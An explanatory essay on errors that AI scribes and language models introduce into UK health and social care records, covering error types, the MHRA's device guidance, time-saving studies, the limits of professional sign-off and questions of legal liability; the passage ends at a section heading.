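# Errors by language models in care records, and how to guard against them

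## How language models write care records, and the kinds of error they make

A care record is the official file that a health or social care service keeps on a person, whom social care staff usually call the service user. It holds visit and consultation notes, needs assessments, letters and care plans. Staff who have never met the person read it to decide what to do next, and managers, funders and courts rely on it as evidence of what happened. Professionals wrote almost all of it themselves until a few years ago, but language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now draft a growing part. A professional must then review each draft and accept it into the record, a step known as sign-off.

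The main tool is the AI scribe, which records a conversation, transcribes it and uses a language model to draft a note, assessment or letter. Health services tend to call it an "ambient scribe" or "ambient voice technology", while councils call it an "AI transcription tool". The council term describes only part of what many of these products do. Parker (2025) pointed out in *Transcribing trust* that many also summarise, write reports or support decisions, and that mistakes in that work can be harder to see than mistakes in a plain transcript.

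Services want scribes to reduce the time staff spend on paperwork. Dumfries and Galloway Council, in Scotland, studied how its children and families social workers spent their time. It found that they worked nine hours a week more than they were paid for, and that administration took up a good part of the week. Stephen Morgan, who runs the service, described the exercise in *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a February 2026 webinar from CELCIS, a children's care centre at the University of Strathclyde. Records written before scribes came into use were also incomplete. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of scribes in dentistry and wider health care, cites nursing research in which half of the patient problems that came up in conversation never reached the notes.

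### From the kitchen table to the record

In an invented case, Joan Pritchard is 81 and lives alone, and a care worker comes four mornings a week to help her wash. A social worker visits to review that help, and Joan's daughter Carol sits in. With their agreement, the social worker puts a phone on the kitchen table and starts an AI scribe. O'Kane and colleagues divide the process that follows into five steps, from microphone to finished record, and any of them can change the account of the visit.

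The microphone records only sound, so it misses Joan gripping the worktop as she stands, unless somebody mentions it. It also misses whatever Carol says at the front door after the recording has stopped. A television adds speech from people who aren't in the room. Some products also clean up the audio before transcribing it. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* suggests that buyers ask whether a product removes interruptions or long silences. Nobody would miss these in a dictated letter, but in a social work visit, a long pause after "Do you feel safe here?" may matter more than anything Joan says.

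Speech recognition software then turns the recording into a transcript, with labels to show who was talking. The usual measure of its accuracy is the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the software replaced, D the number it dropped, I the number it inserted, and N the number of words in a correct transcript. The error rate weights every word equally. If the software dropped a single "not" from a 3,000-word conversation, the rate would rise by about 0.03 percentage points, even though the sentence would then mean the opposite.

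O'Kane and colleagues also warn that a low average error rate can hide clinically serious errors, including errors of negation. They describe a test of ten systems on orthodontic notes read aloud, in which one system changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day to at least ten minutes. Other research in their review found that systems often mistranscribed or dropped small replies such as "mm-hm" and "uh-uh", which may be the only yes or no a person gives. Background noise and several voices at once lower accuracy. Dementia, speech impairments and speaking English as a second language also appear to lower it. Systems can also label speakers wrongly, attributing one person's words to another.

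Next the language model, which has learned to predict the next word from large quantities of text, writes the draft. It works from the transcript, a template and sometimes extra material from the existing record. The template supplies headings such as personal care, mobility and the person's own views. Forty minutes of talk has to fit on a page or two, so the model leaves most of it out. Choosing what to leave out takes judgement, as O'Kane and colleagues observe, whereas a transcript only has to match what people said.

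Models can also add content at the same step. A model that has learned what such documents usually say tends to write a plausible sentence under a heading even when nobody at the visit mentioned the subject. If it also has last year's assessment, it can present last year's facts as current. NHS England warns of a subtler error, in which the product mistakes a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. Its guidance also distinguishes between summaries that copy wording directly from the transcript and those that combine information into new text. The second kind reads better, but a reviewer will find it harder to trace each sentence back to a specific point in the conversation.

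The professional is then supposed to sign off the draft. NHS England tells services to ensure that users review and approve a product's output before anything else is done with it. In Dumfries and Galloway, according to Morgan, the rule is that "every single note must be edited", and the worker who edits the note owns it. The professional can correct any earlier error at this stage if they notice it, but that depends on having something to compare the draft with. Products differ in how long they keep the audio and transcript, and O'Kane and colleagues report a preference for automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects privacy, but afterwards nobody can establish what Joan said.

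Last, the text goes into the record. Some products write to it directly, but in Dumfries and Galloway staff copy the edited note into Mosaic, the council's case management system. NHS England treats copying as a separate risk and wants scribes to connect to the record system, partly because manual copying can introduce errors and partly because a note kept in a separate program can end up in the wrong person's file. Pasting can also cut off the last paragraph.

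### Other paperwork

A model can write several documents from one recording, so the social worker might also ask for a plain-language letter to Joan and a referral to another service. Health products may also add clinical codes, the standard labels that let computers search and count records. A wrong code can accompany accurate prose, and someone who reads only the prose won't see the error.

Other jobs start from documents instead of a conversation. Beth Weaver, a professor of social work, mentioned several in CELCIS's *Is AI your new critical friend in social work practice?* (2026): summarising assessments, retrieving information from case systems, and building chronologies, the dated lists of events that social workers use to see patterns in a family's history. A UK government programme includes a tool to draft the discharge summaries that hospitals have to write when patients leave. Fenning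 (2026), in *AI in Local Government*, says councils have used AI to help complete education, health and care plans, which set out the support for a child with special educational needs.

A social worker can check a visit note against their memory of the visit, but nobody remembers a 400-page file, and rereading it would use up the time the summary saved. Sam Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, had language models produce about 30,000 summaries of real case notes from over 600 people, changing only the person's gender. Meta's Llama 3 wrote similar summaries for men and women, but Google's Gemma did not. In an example that Parker quotes, Mr Jones was "unable to access the community", while Mrs Jones, on identical facts, was "able to manage her daily activities". LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* reported that words such as "disabled"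 and "complex" appeared significantly more often for men. Both models are now old, and the result is little evidence about any particular product on sale today. The difficulty for reviewers still applies, though, since someone who saw only Mrs Jones's summary would have found nothing in it to object to.

### Four kinds of error

A draft record of Joan's visit could contain four kinds of error. An *omission* is something established in the conversation or source record that the draft leaves out. A *fabrication*, which many researchers call a hallucination, is a statement in the draft with no basis in its source. A *distortion* is an incorrect record of something a person really said, such as a changed dose, a lost "not", or a plan recorded as already carried out. *Misplaced text* is worded correctly but appears under the wrong heading or the wrong person's name.

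| Kind of error | At the visit | Wording in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | Joan mentions that she fell twice last month on her way to the toilet at night. | Nothing about falls. |
| Fabrication | Nobody asks Joan what she thinks of her care. | "Joan is happy with her current care." |
| Distortion | Joan says, "I can't get in the bath without help." | "Joan can get in the bath without help." |
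| Misplaced text | Carol says that she has hurt her own back and must not lift. | Under Joan's health: "Back injury. Must not lift." |

A draft containing all of these errors would still be grammatical, tidy and quite believable. A reader could see and question three of them, but the fourth is an omission, because the draft leaves out the falls. O'Kane and colleagues suggest that omissions may be especially hard to find because the reviewer has to recognise what is absent.

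Some errors fit more than one category. Carol's back injury is misplaced text, but it is also missing from the part of the form about Carol, and a strict auditor could call it a fabrication about Joan. The "not" could have been lost in speech recognition or in drafting, and the finished sentence doesn't show which. Classifying such errors differently changes the totals, which is one reason published error rates disagree.

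### How a wrong sentence travels

Suppose the social worker is running late, skims the draft and signs it. The sentence about the bath then goes from the visit note into the formal assessment, where it counts as evidence of whether Joan legally qualifies for council support. In England, regulations under the Care Act 2014 set the threshold. Broadly, an adult qualifies if an impairment or illness leaves them unable to achieve at least two outcomes on a list, with a significant effect on their wellbeing. The list includes keeping clean and using one's home safely. The lost "not" removes the evidence that Joan can't keep clean, and the missing falls remove much of the evidence that she can't use her home safely. If those were the two outcomes that qualified her, she now appears not to qualify.

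The manager who approves funding has no reason to hesitate, because the form is consistent and the fabricated line describes Joan as content. The council ends her morning visits. Nobody refers her to a falls service, because nothing in the file shows that she has fallen. Nobody offers Carol an assessment of her own needs as a carer, though she has a bad back and will soon be helping her mother in and out of the bath. If Joan goes into hospital that winter, the ward may plan her discharge on the assumption that she can bathe alone.

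Six months later a different social worker asks a language model to summarise the file. By this time the bath sentence is in the visit note, the assessment and a letter to Joan's GP. A reader will naturally take the agreement between the three documents as confirmation, although the sentence in two of them was copied from the first. The new summary may be faithful to the file, in which case checking it line by line against the file would not reveal the mistake. Only the original conversation could reveal it, and the service may have deleted the recording.

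Errors can also make a person seem more at risk than they are. Social workers have reported drafts with invented references to suicidal thoughts. A missed fabrication can have professional repercussions for the social worker, and legal ones if it reaches a court as evidence, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article on research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society.

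Joan could also stop all this herself, because she was there. If the council sends her the assessment and she reads it, she can ring to complain that she has not got into a bath alone for two years. Data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate records corrected. But the right is little use to a man with advanced dementia who does not remember the visit, someone who cannot read the letter, or a woman who fears she will lose her care if she argues. The software also transcribes the speech of some of these people worst, so their records may well contain more errors to begin with.

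They also depend more on the record in daily life. A new care worker can ask Joan what she needs help with, but has to go by the file for a person who cannot speak or remember, so an error in the file leads directly to the wrong care.

An error in a child's record can go uncorrected for decades. A six-year-old will not correct a social worker's note, and by the time she asks for her file as an adult, there may be nobody left who can. Morgan told CELCIS that the file is "a record of their life - not just a social work record". He believes the new notes give those adults a fuller account of their early years. That may be so, but if the account included an invented episode, they would find it hard to recognise it as wrong.

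### How far these tools have spread

Adoption figures need careful reading because some measure access to a tool, some measure use of any AI, and others measure plans to try it.

In health care, the push to use scribes has come from NHS England, which promoted them nationally in January 2026 and published a registry on which suppliers certify themselves against its standards. Hassey and Gooch (2026) describe this in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, an essay critical of the tools. The evaluation behind the announcement covered more than 17,000 patient encounters, and the results they quote from it concern time, such as a saving of two to three minutes per consultation. According to the charity CARE, 98% of GPs had access to AI transcription through a single platform, Accurx, by February 2026, though this figure does not show how many used it.

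In July, NHS England's Midlands region chose Heidi Healthcare as its only supplier of AI documentation, according to *Bringing AI-Powered Voice Technology to NHS Frontline Care* (Robinson, 2026). The same month, *NHS rolls out Microsoft Copilot to 505,000 clinicians* (Shroff, 2026) reported the rollout of a general-purpose assistant that can transcribe, among many other things. In August 2026, TechRadar's *'Patients are ready for this'* reported that 90% of NHS staff use AI at work. That figure comes from a survey by Heidi, which sells scribes, and "AI at work" covers much more than notes.

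The broadest survey of councils is the Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025), which ran in England from December 2024 to February 2025. Among respondents that were using or exploring AI, 44% had applied it in adult health and social care and 31% in children's. Only a third of councils replied, and the question covered AI of every kind. Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds* (June 2025) gives more direct evidence from practitioners. Of its 861 respondents, 30% were using AI tools in their daily work, up from 21% of 713 in a similar poll about a year earlier.

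Parker reports that 85 local authorities used a single transcription tool during 2025. In a report published in April 2026, Fenning reviewed 101 case studies of AI in local government, 17 of them from social care, and found that note-taking and transcription were among the most common uses. Many staff may still not use a tool their council has bought. Dumfries and Galloway, for example, had trained 1,100 people by February 2026 and had about 300 regular users.

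Much less is known about the care homes and home care agencies that look after people day to day. *Care leaders lack regulatory clarity around AI governance, research finds* (Lepone, October 2026) reports a survey with 26 respondents, in which most care leaders used AI daily and had taken on the extra job of checking its output for accuracy and completeness.

These figures show that machine drafts are already going into care records, but not how many entries began that way or how many of those are wrong. The people responsible for the drafts disagree about how to keep them safe. NHS England and Morgan rely heavily on the professional who reviews the text and answers for it. Parker objects that frontline staff may be taking on risks they have no means of assessing, and wants much more testing and regulation before a tool reaches them. Andrew Reece of the British Association of Social Workers,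 in a comment on the Ada Lovelace research that CARE quoted, said that the time a social worker spends writing "helps you make sense of what you have heard". He worries about losing that benefit, which no check on the finished text would restore. All of them would accept that a fluent draft should not go straight into the record.

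## The case for relying on the professional who checks and signs

Hospital consultants have always read the letters they dictate before signing them, because the secretaries who type them mishear things. People who would rely on sign-off think an AI scribe does the same clerical job and decides nothing about Joan Pritchard's care. The social worker who sat in her kitchen can tell whether the draft is accurate, and can add what the microphone missed, such as Joan's grip on the worktop. The social worker also answers for the text, as a named person with a professional registration to lose. Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*, which covers trials in three English councils, quotes one practitioner who said "I take ownership" and refused to paste in a full summary and call it an assessment.

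Supporters also compare the draft with the notes it replaces. Social workers traditionally take few notes during a visit, to keep the conversation personal, and then need longer to write the report, according to the Local Government Association's *Kingston Council*. Their unaided records therefore depend partly on memory and are sometimes written late. Doctors' notes have gaps too. One GP said that older colleagues might write little more than that they had seen the patient and the patient was fine (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026, *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*). A scribe produces its draft within minutes, while the professional still remembers the conversation. If the reviewed draft is no worse than the note the same tired professional would have written alone, and it takes less time, the service and the people it looks after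 both gain.

### What the regulator decided

On 29 July 2026 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, took a position that fits this view. Under its guidance, *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), a scribe that only transcribes, summarises or drafts for a clinician to review does not count as a medical device in Great Britain. Earlier guidance had looked stricter. Sinclair McAusland explained in *AI-Enabled Ambient Scribing in Healthcare*, a law firm's note on the earlier guidance, that a transcriber would be a device if it produced summaries for a medical purpose.

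The law has not changed. A product is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, preventing, monitoring or treating disease. The MHRA determines that intention from the labelling, the instructions for use and the promotional material, including websites and sales presentations. Containing a language model or being used in a hospital does not by itself make a product a medical device. The agency gives the example of software that only reproduces a medical text on screen, even though a doctor may well use the text to reach a diagnosis.

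By the same reasoning, a scribe does not become a medical device by writing up a consultation, sorting the contents into medication lists, drafting a discharge letter partly from the existing record, or suggesting clinical codes for conditions that someone named. In all five of the MHRA's examples of products that are not devices, a clinician reviews the output, and the manufacturer does not intend the product to add its own recommendations.

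Three of the nine examples show when a product counts as a device. The scribe in Example 2 is not a device. It summarises a consultation, and the clinician edits the summary before saving it to the patient's record. The scribe in Example 7 works the same way, but it is a device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes". The AI agent in Example 8 is also a device. It saves its own transcript to the record without review, works out which follow-up tests the patient needs, and orders them.

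Device status therefore doesn't depend on how often a summary is wrong, since the same software with the same error rate may or may not count as a device. This is fairly reasonable, because a clinician who has bought help with diagnosis will probably rely on the text more than one who has bought help with typing. Example 8 is harder to interpret because it differs from the plain scribe in two ways. Nobody reviews the output, and the software makes treatment decisions. None of the nine examples is a scribe that only files plain summaries without review, although an ordinary scribe becomes one when a busy clinician approves drafts without reading them.

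A general disclaimer such as "this product is not for diagnosis" does not let a manufacturer avoid the rules if the sales material implies otherwise. A fabricated diagnosis in a summary does not by itself give a product a new purpose, but the MHRA expects manufacturers to reduce that known hazard through design and treats warnings as the weakest protection.

A device that supplies decisive information for a diagnosis falls into Class IIa, and an independent approved body must certify it before sale. Device manufacturers must also monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the regulator. The manufacturer of a plain scribe has none of these duties under device law, which worries critics of the guidance. The examples all involve clinicians and patients. A council's tool for drafting needs assessments would presumably fall outside device law even more easily, because deciding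 whether someone qualifies for help with washing is not diagnosis or treatment.

The technology industry welcomed the decision. *Ambient voice technology regulation* (2026), a statement from the trade body techUK, describes most scribes on the market as administrative tools and the earlier approach as a "cautionary, interim position". techUK argues that regulating a scribe like an algorithm for reading medical scans would be neither proportionate nor coherent, and adds that NHS buyers can still insist on device classification. techUK represents companies that would otherwise pay for certification, but its point about proportion is valid regardless. A misread scan calls for different controls from a misspelt name, and a lost "not" in a care assessment falls somewhere between the two.

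### What services still have to do

The MHRA leaves the safe use of scribes that are not medical devices to others and refers adopters in England to NHS England, whose guidance is now in its third version. The professional's check is backed by duties on her organisation, which has to assign a clinical safety officer and complete the documents that a national safety standard, DCB0160, requires. These include a hazard log, which is a running list of the ways the product could contribute to harm and the controls against each, and a safety case, which is a written argument, based on evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The supplier must meet a companion standard, DCB0129, whether or not its product is a device.

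The log for a scribe on Joan's kitchen table might include the entry "draft omits a fall". The control listed beside it would very likely be that the social worker reads the draft before approving it, so the paperwork can depend on the same review it is meant to support.

NHS England asks that users approve every output and that training reinforce their duty to revise drafts. Services should audit finished documentation, review incident reports, and collect their own monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. A pilot may last up to four months, and suppliers must still meet all the requirements during it. NHS England lists automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking, among the risks to manage.

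Monitoring has to continue because suppliers keep changing their products. Afshar and Baumann (2026), in *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence*, warned that a hospital cannot control sudden updates or be sure that a scribe works the same way in week 15 as in week 2. A summary that professionals had learned to trust could change without their knowing. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), the letter that accompanied the July decision, therefore asks boards to secure contractual rights to audit suppliers and deal with poor performance, including when the AI model changes. The MHRA's chief executive also signed the letter.

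Some of this support is weaker than it appears. Suppliers self-certify on NHS England's registry, and NHS England makes only preliminary checks that their submissions are complete. It planned to publish templates for hazard logs and safety cases in early 2026, but its adoption page lists release dates for such material across 2026 and 2027. Liability is also unsettled, and there is little case law. If nobody else can be held liable for an error, the claim may fall on the trust or GP practice, which cannot delegate its duty of care to a supplier.

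### How much time scribes save

How much time a scribe saves matters to the argument, because the saving has to cover the time spent checking. Electronic record systems log how long clinicians spend in their notes, and the better studies use those logs instead of clinicians' estimates.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient doctors in 14 specialties to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use a rival scribe called Nabla, or work as usual. Over two months, time spent on notes fell by 9.5% with Nabla relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). It fell by 1.7% with DAX, which was indistinguishable from no change. Doctors used the scribes in only about a third of visits, which probably diluted the effect. The trial took place at a single academic centre.

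Afshar and Baumann's trial randomly assigned 66 clinicians to start using another scribe, Abridge, in one of three waves six weeks apart. Clinicians spent about 22 minutes less a day on notes when using it, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. That result held after the researchers removed extreme values. Clinicians also appeared to work half an hour less a day outside normal hours, but this reduction shrank to about 11 minutes and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers excluded the top 3% of observations.

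*Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*, a much larger study published by Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues in April 2026, was not randomised. It compared 1,809 clinicians who received a scribe with 6,772 who did not, at five US academic centres. It tracked how each group's time changed, so that a general trend would not count as an effect of the scribe. Clinicians with a scribe spent 16 minutes less on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient care, a fall of about 10%. Those who used it for at least half their visits saved 27 minutes. Out-of-hours work did not fall significantly. Most of the clinicians with a scribe had chosen to have one, and people who expect to benefit from a tool may be more likely to benefit from it.

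Part of the saved time went into seeing patients, about one extra visit a fortnight. The British Association of Social Workers has raised the same possibility for its members, asking whether time saved will go to relationships with people or just to bigger caseloads.

AI scribes can reduce the time spent writing without shortening appointments. In *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, a simulation of primary care visits, documentation fell from 36.3% of the encounter to 11.2%, but encounters were not significantly shorter once reviewing and editing were included. Cresswell and colleagues interviewed 45 people in a 2025 NHS pilot in the Midlands and found something similar. Clinicians spent time cutting irrelevant detail and adding what the scribe had missed, including drug doses, and this offset the gains. One GP needed five minutes to read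 what had happened at a previous consultation, when their own brief notes would have taken 20 seconds. The follow-up came only weeks after the start, so some of these problems may have been temporary, but long notes take every later reader more time.

### What staff say they gain

Clinicians report more relief than one would expect from the logs. In the Lukac trial, both scribe groups improved by just under three points on a questionnaire about burnout and working conditions, scored from 10 to 50. In the Afshar trial, exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points on a five-point scale. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a study of 263 clinicians in six US health systems, found that burnout among outpatient staff fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days, though the study had no comparison group.

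The pooled studies give stronger evidence that scribes reduce burnout than of how much they reduce it. In *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, Gong, Bang and Lee (2026) combined three studies and found that scribes roughly halved the odds of burnout. But their predicted range for a new service ran from almost no burnout to nearly four times the odds, and they rated the certainty of the evidence as low. Most participants were volunteers who had adopted scribes early.

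Harvey, Morita and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, compared clinicians' impressions of their workload with computer logs at a Hawaiian medical group. They surveyed 79 clinicians before and during a three-month pilot. The number who said they spent eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic fell from 25 to 6. The logs, which were analysed only for the heaviest users, showed that out-of-hours work fell by less than four minutes a day, which could have been chance. Time in notes across the whole day fell by 13.6 minutes. The survey also included lighter users, so the two results aren't exactly comparable, but it would be strange if those users had saved more time. The scribe may well have made the work feel easier, which is worth having, but these results don't show that clinicians have hours to spare for checking.

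That gap matters when reading the council figures, which are far larger and come from pilots of Magic Notes, a scribe made by the company Beam. Social workers in Kingston reported spending 50 to 60% less time on case notes and assessments, in a pilot that grew from three of them to just over ten. Ealing calculated that administrative time fell by 44 to 50%. Somerset Council's *Somerset social workers save time on admin thanks to AI tool* describes a pilot with 20 staff, in which practitioners in children's services reported saving around 11 hours a week.

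Swindon Borough Council's *Council completes AI trial to enhance Adult Social Care services* contains the most detailed claim. It reports that the time needed to write up a Care Act assessment fell from four hours to an hour and a half, and the conversation itself from 90 minutes to 35. The faster write-up is a clear gain if the assessments are as good. The shorter conversation, which the council presents as efficiency, is a more doubtful gain, because a person like Joan might have mentioned her falls in the 55 minutes that were cut.

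Social work assessments are longer than clinic notes, so larger savings are plausible. But none of these figures comes from a randomised trial, and Parker reported that councils under pressure were running light-touch pilots with too little independent and systematic evaluation. Researchers from the Alan Turing Institute carried out the study of 91 staff in Swindon, Barnet and Camden that Community Care described, but Beam itself commissioned it. Staff rated the tool 4.26 out of 5, but also described edits that took a long time, partly because the software was slow to process changes.

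### The premise

The whole view depends on one premise: that review finds the errors that matter, at a cost below the time the draft saves.

The Hawaiian logs show how little time a clinician can have to check a note. Among heavy users, time in notes fell from 7.1 minutes per appointment to 5.6. The average note was 6,121 characters, or about a thousand words, and reading it in full at an ordinary pace would take around four minutes. That leaves roughly a minute and a half to compare it with memory and correct it. Another 90 seconds of checking per patient would cancel the saving. Social workers might have more time to check. If Swindon's figures are right, a social worker could spend an extra hour comparing each assessment with the transcript and still finish an hour and a half sooner than before.

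It is harder to tell from this research whether reviewers find the errors. Doctors in the Lukac trial reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally", averaging 2.7 for one scribe and 2.8 for the other on a five-point scale. Review therefore caught some errors, but the doctors could report only those they noticed. In the study by Harvey and colleagues, clinicians also audited their own notes, rating 87% of 494 favourably for accuracy and leaving 21% unedited. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an Australian outpatient trial, 58% of drafts went into the record without modification. Some of those drafts must have been good enough to leave alone, but others may have been read in a hurry, and the percentage doesn't separate the two.

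Gong and colleagues use the term "verification burden" for the mental work of supervising a machine's output. None of the 21 studies they reviewed had measured it with a validated instrument. The trials give decent evidence that scribes relieve the people who use them, but their designs could not test how well sign-off works as a safeguard. Such a test would require knowing which errors a draft contained before the reviewer opened it.

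## The case for testing products and holding organisations responsible

A social worker who checks her own drafts learns little about the product that wrote them. Suppose an AI scribe invents something serious in one note out of every 200. A social worker who writes five notes a day would meet such an error about once every two months, and might well blame a bad recording. A council with 300 people using the scribe at the same rate would have seven or eight of these errors every working day. By testing the product before buying it and sampling notes afterwards, the council could find a pattern that the social worker can't see from her own notes. She probably didn't choose the product either.

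People who want products tested and organisations held responsible still want professionals to read their drafts. But they object that signing a draft moves the risk from the company that built the tool, and the organisation that bought it, to the person least able to assess it. They want suppliers to show that an AI scribe is safe before anyone buys it, and organisations to keep checking it once staff are using it. The Medical Protection Society's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) calls someone in the signer's position a "liability sink", meaning the obvious target for a claim about a system they barely control. The society, which defends doctors against such claims, includes AI scribes among the tools it is worried about.

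### Objections to the July guidance

The MHRA's decision that a plain scribe is not a medical device intensified the dispute, because NHS policy had been stricter. HSJ (2026), a journal for health service managers, reported that NHS England had warned trusts a year earlier against using tools without at least Class I status, the lowest-risk category of device. NHS England's supplier registry, meant to bring order to what one official called a "Wild West" market, had the same requirement.

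The Royal College of Physicians, which represents hospital doctors, thinks the MHRA has misdescribed the technology. The college calls scribes "inference machines" because they select what is important enough to include. If a model leaves Joan Pritchard's falls out of a summary, the next doctor will make decisions without knowing about them. The college regards this selection of information as effectively decision support.

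It also objects that similar products could face different rules because of their marketing. The MHRA more or less concedes this by calling two of its example scribes "identical in function", though only one counts as a device. A supplier could apparently take its product outside device law by rewriting its sales material. The objection applies as much to the law as to the regulator's reading of it.

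The college's other main complaint is that clinicians and trusts will now bear more of the responsibility for omissions and inaccuracies. Anne Kinderlerer, its digital health lead, warned that weak regulation now could lead to failures, a loss of confidence and then much tighter restrictions. She also feared a patchwork of tools that cannot work with patient records. That worry seems less serious, because NHS England has told trusts to buy products that connect to their record systems, whatever the products' legal status.

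The BMJ's *AI scribes* reports that doctors and patient advocates were dismayed at having doctors judge the accuracy of products they have no training to assess. One issue they raised was lossy compression, in which software discards sound it treats as inessential before transcribing the rest. If it removed a quiet "no", the doctor reading the transcript would see nothing missing. A laboratory could measure how often this happens by testing the product on recordings whose contents are known.

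The Ada Lovelace Institute's interviews with 39 social workers in 17 local authorities raised similar concerns. *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*, an article in the British Association of Social Workers' magazine, quotes one who had seen wrong names, and somebody's talk about their cat, on a child's file. Managers described pressure to show a return on the investment, and one wanted to find out whether social workers could make two home visits a day instead of one. Another interviewee said that team discussions were more often about time saved than quality. The institute urged regulators, councils and sector bodies to issue guidance with "clear accountability structures". The interviews show that some errors got past sign-off, though they can't show how common such errors are.

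### Why design comes before vigilance

Safety engineers rank controls by how much they depend on a person doing the right thing every time. The best control removes the hazard through design. Protective measures, which stop the hazard from reaching anyone, rank second, and warnings rank last. A guard on a saw still protects a tired operator who may overlook a warning sign.

This could apply to a scribe that invents the sentence "Joan is happy with her current care". A design control might leave the heading blank unless the software could match the sentence to something in the transcript. A protective measure might allow the sentence in the draft but block filing until the social worker had opened the transcript passage it was supposedly based on. A warning would be a line at the top of the screen saying that AI makes mistakes. An instruction to check every draft is better than a warning because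 training and professional discipline support it, but both fail when she has three visits to write up at six o'clock and too little time to check.

The MHRA expects manufacturers to follow the same order, so critics can fairly ask why vigilance should be the main protection against errors from a plain scribe. But the ranking doesn't prove that any particular design works. A matching rule strict enough to stop every fabrication might also delete true statements that the model had paraphrased. Omissions are even harder to design out, because a summary has to leave out most of the conversation. Design changes therefore need as much testing as the original product. NHS England already advises buyers to ask suppliers for evidence on accuracy, including rates of errors and omissions validated by the kinds of people who will use the product. A buyer that insisted on this evidence, and tried the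 scribe on recordings of its own service users, would do much of what the critics want.

### Who would be liable for one wrong letter

Suppose Joan goes to a hospital clinic about her dizziness, and the consultant tells her to halve her dose of blood pressure tablets. The scribe's draft letter to her GP says to double it. The consultant signs the letter, the GP changes the prescription, and Joan faints and breaks her hip.

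English law has no special rules for harm caused by AI. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, published a statement on how existing law would deal with such harm. The statement is not binding, as Stevens & Bolton's *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) points out. Few cases have reached the courts, as the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court noted when the statement came out, so what follows is partly a forecast.

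Joan would have to prove that the consultant was negligent and that the negligence probably caused her injury. A court would ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as the consultant did, and whether their view stood up to logical analysis. The law firm Clyde & Co applied the taskforce's statement to medicine in *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), and concluded that professionals risk a finding of negligence if they fail to oversee a system's output or don't understand the tool well enough. A consultant who signed the letter unread would be in an especially weak position, because NHS England tells users to review everything. A correct letter would have prevented the fall, so causation looks simple, but Joan would need to establish what the consultant said. If the trust had deleted the recording, the case might depend on two people's memories.

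The consultant probably wouldn't pay the damages herself. NHS Resolution, which runs the health service's indemnity schemes in England, covers negligence claims even where employees treating NHS patients used AI in ways their organisation had not approved. The term "liability sink" therefore overstates the financial risk to a hospital employee, and better describes a doctor in private practice who arranges her own cover. An NHS consultant could still face a complaint and an investigation by her professional regulator, and NHS Resolution does not cover the defence of criminal charges for gross negligence.

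As an employer, the trust is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, so it must pay even if its managers did nothing wrong. Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* explains that nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself, because software is not a legal person. But the trust also owes Joan a non-delegable duty of care, which it keeps even when somebody else does part of the work. NHS England bases this duty on the trust's continuing control of, and responsibility for, her treatment. It says the trust may be liable even where the supplier ordinarily would be, if the supplier has too little cover or won't accept full responsibility. The trust may then pursue the supplier.

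Even with these duties, Joan could be just as badly hurt and have no successful claim if the consultant read the letter carefully and the error was one that a competent doctor could miss. Clyde & Co expects a defendant to argue that reasonable reliance on the tool was not negligent. If that argument succeeded, the claim against the clinician would fail. The non-delegable duty might not help Joan either, because such duties generally require reasonable care and do not guarantee a correct letter.

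NHS Resolution considers claims against the NHS body "far more likely" than claims against the developer. A trust that pays out can try to recover the money from the supplier under its contract, or through a 1978 Act that lets people liable for the same damage share the cost. The contract's terms matter because some AI companies include clauses that limit or exclude their responsibility, as the Medical Protection Society complained in the Law Society of Ireland's *Liability ‘gap’ in AI health guidance* (2026).

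Joan might prefer to sue the supplier directly under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It imposes strict liability, so she would have to prove that a defective product injured her but not that anyone was careless. Parliament passed it with physical goods in mind, and software sold on its own probably doesn't count as a product. The Medical Protection Society wants AI systems brought under strict liability. A new EU directive does this, and the society expects it to apply in Northern Ireland from 9 December 2026. For the rest of the UK, the Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, which opened in October 2026, provisionally proposes counting software and AI as products and letting courts presume a defect in some cases where proof is exceptionally difficult, unless the producer can show otherwise. The commission expects to publish final recommendations in late 2027, and Parliament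 would then have to act on them.

This would not help Joan much if the error were in her council assessment. The 1987 Act covers injury and some property damage, so she could not claim under it for the loss of her morning visits alone. The council, like any other employer, is vicariously liable for its social workers, but it is much less clear whether it owes her a non-delegable duty when it assesses her needs. The taskforce's statement concerns private law, while a challenge to the council's decision would mostly fall under public law. Joan's quickest remedy would probably be a complaint and a new assessment.

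### What device rules would add

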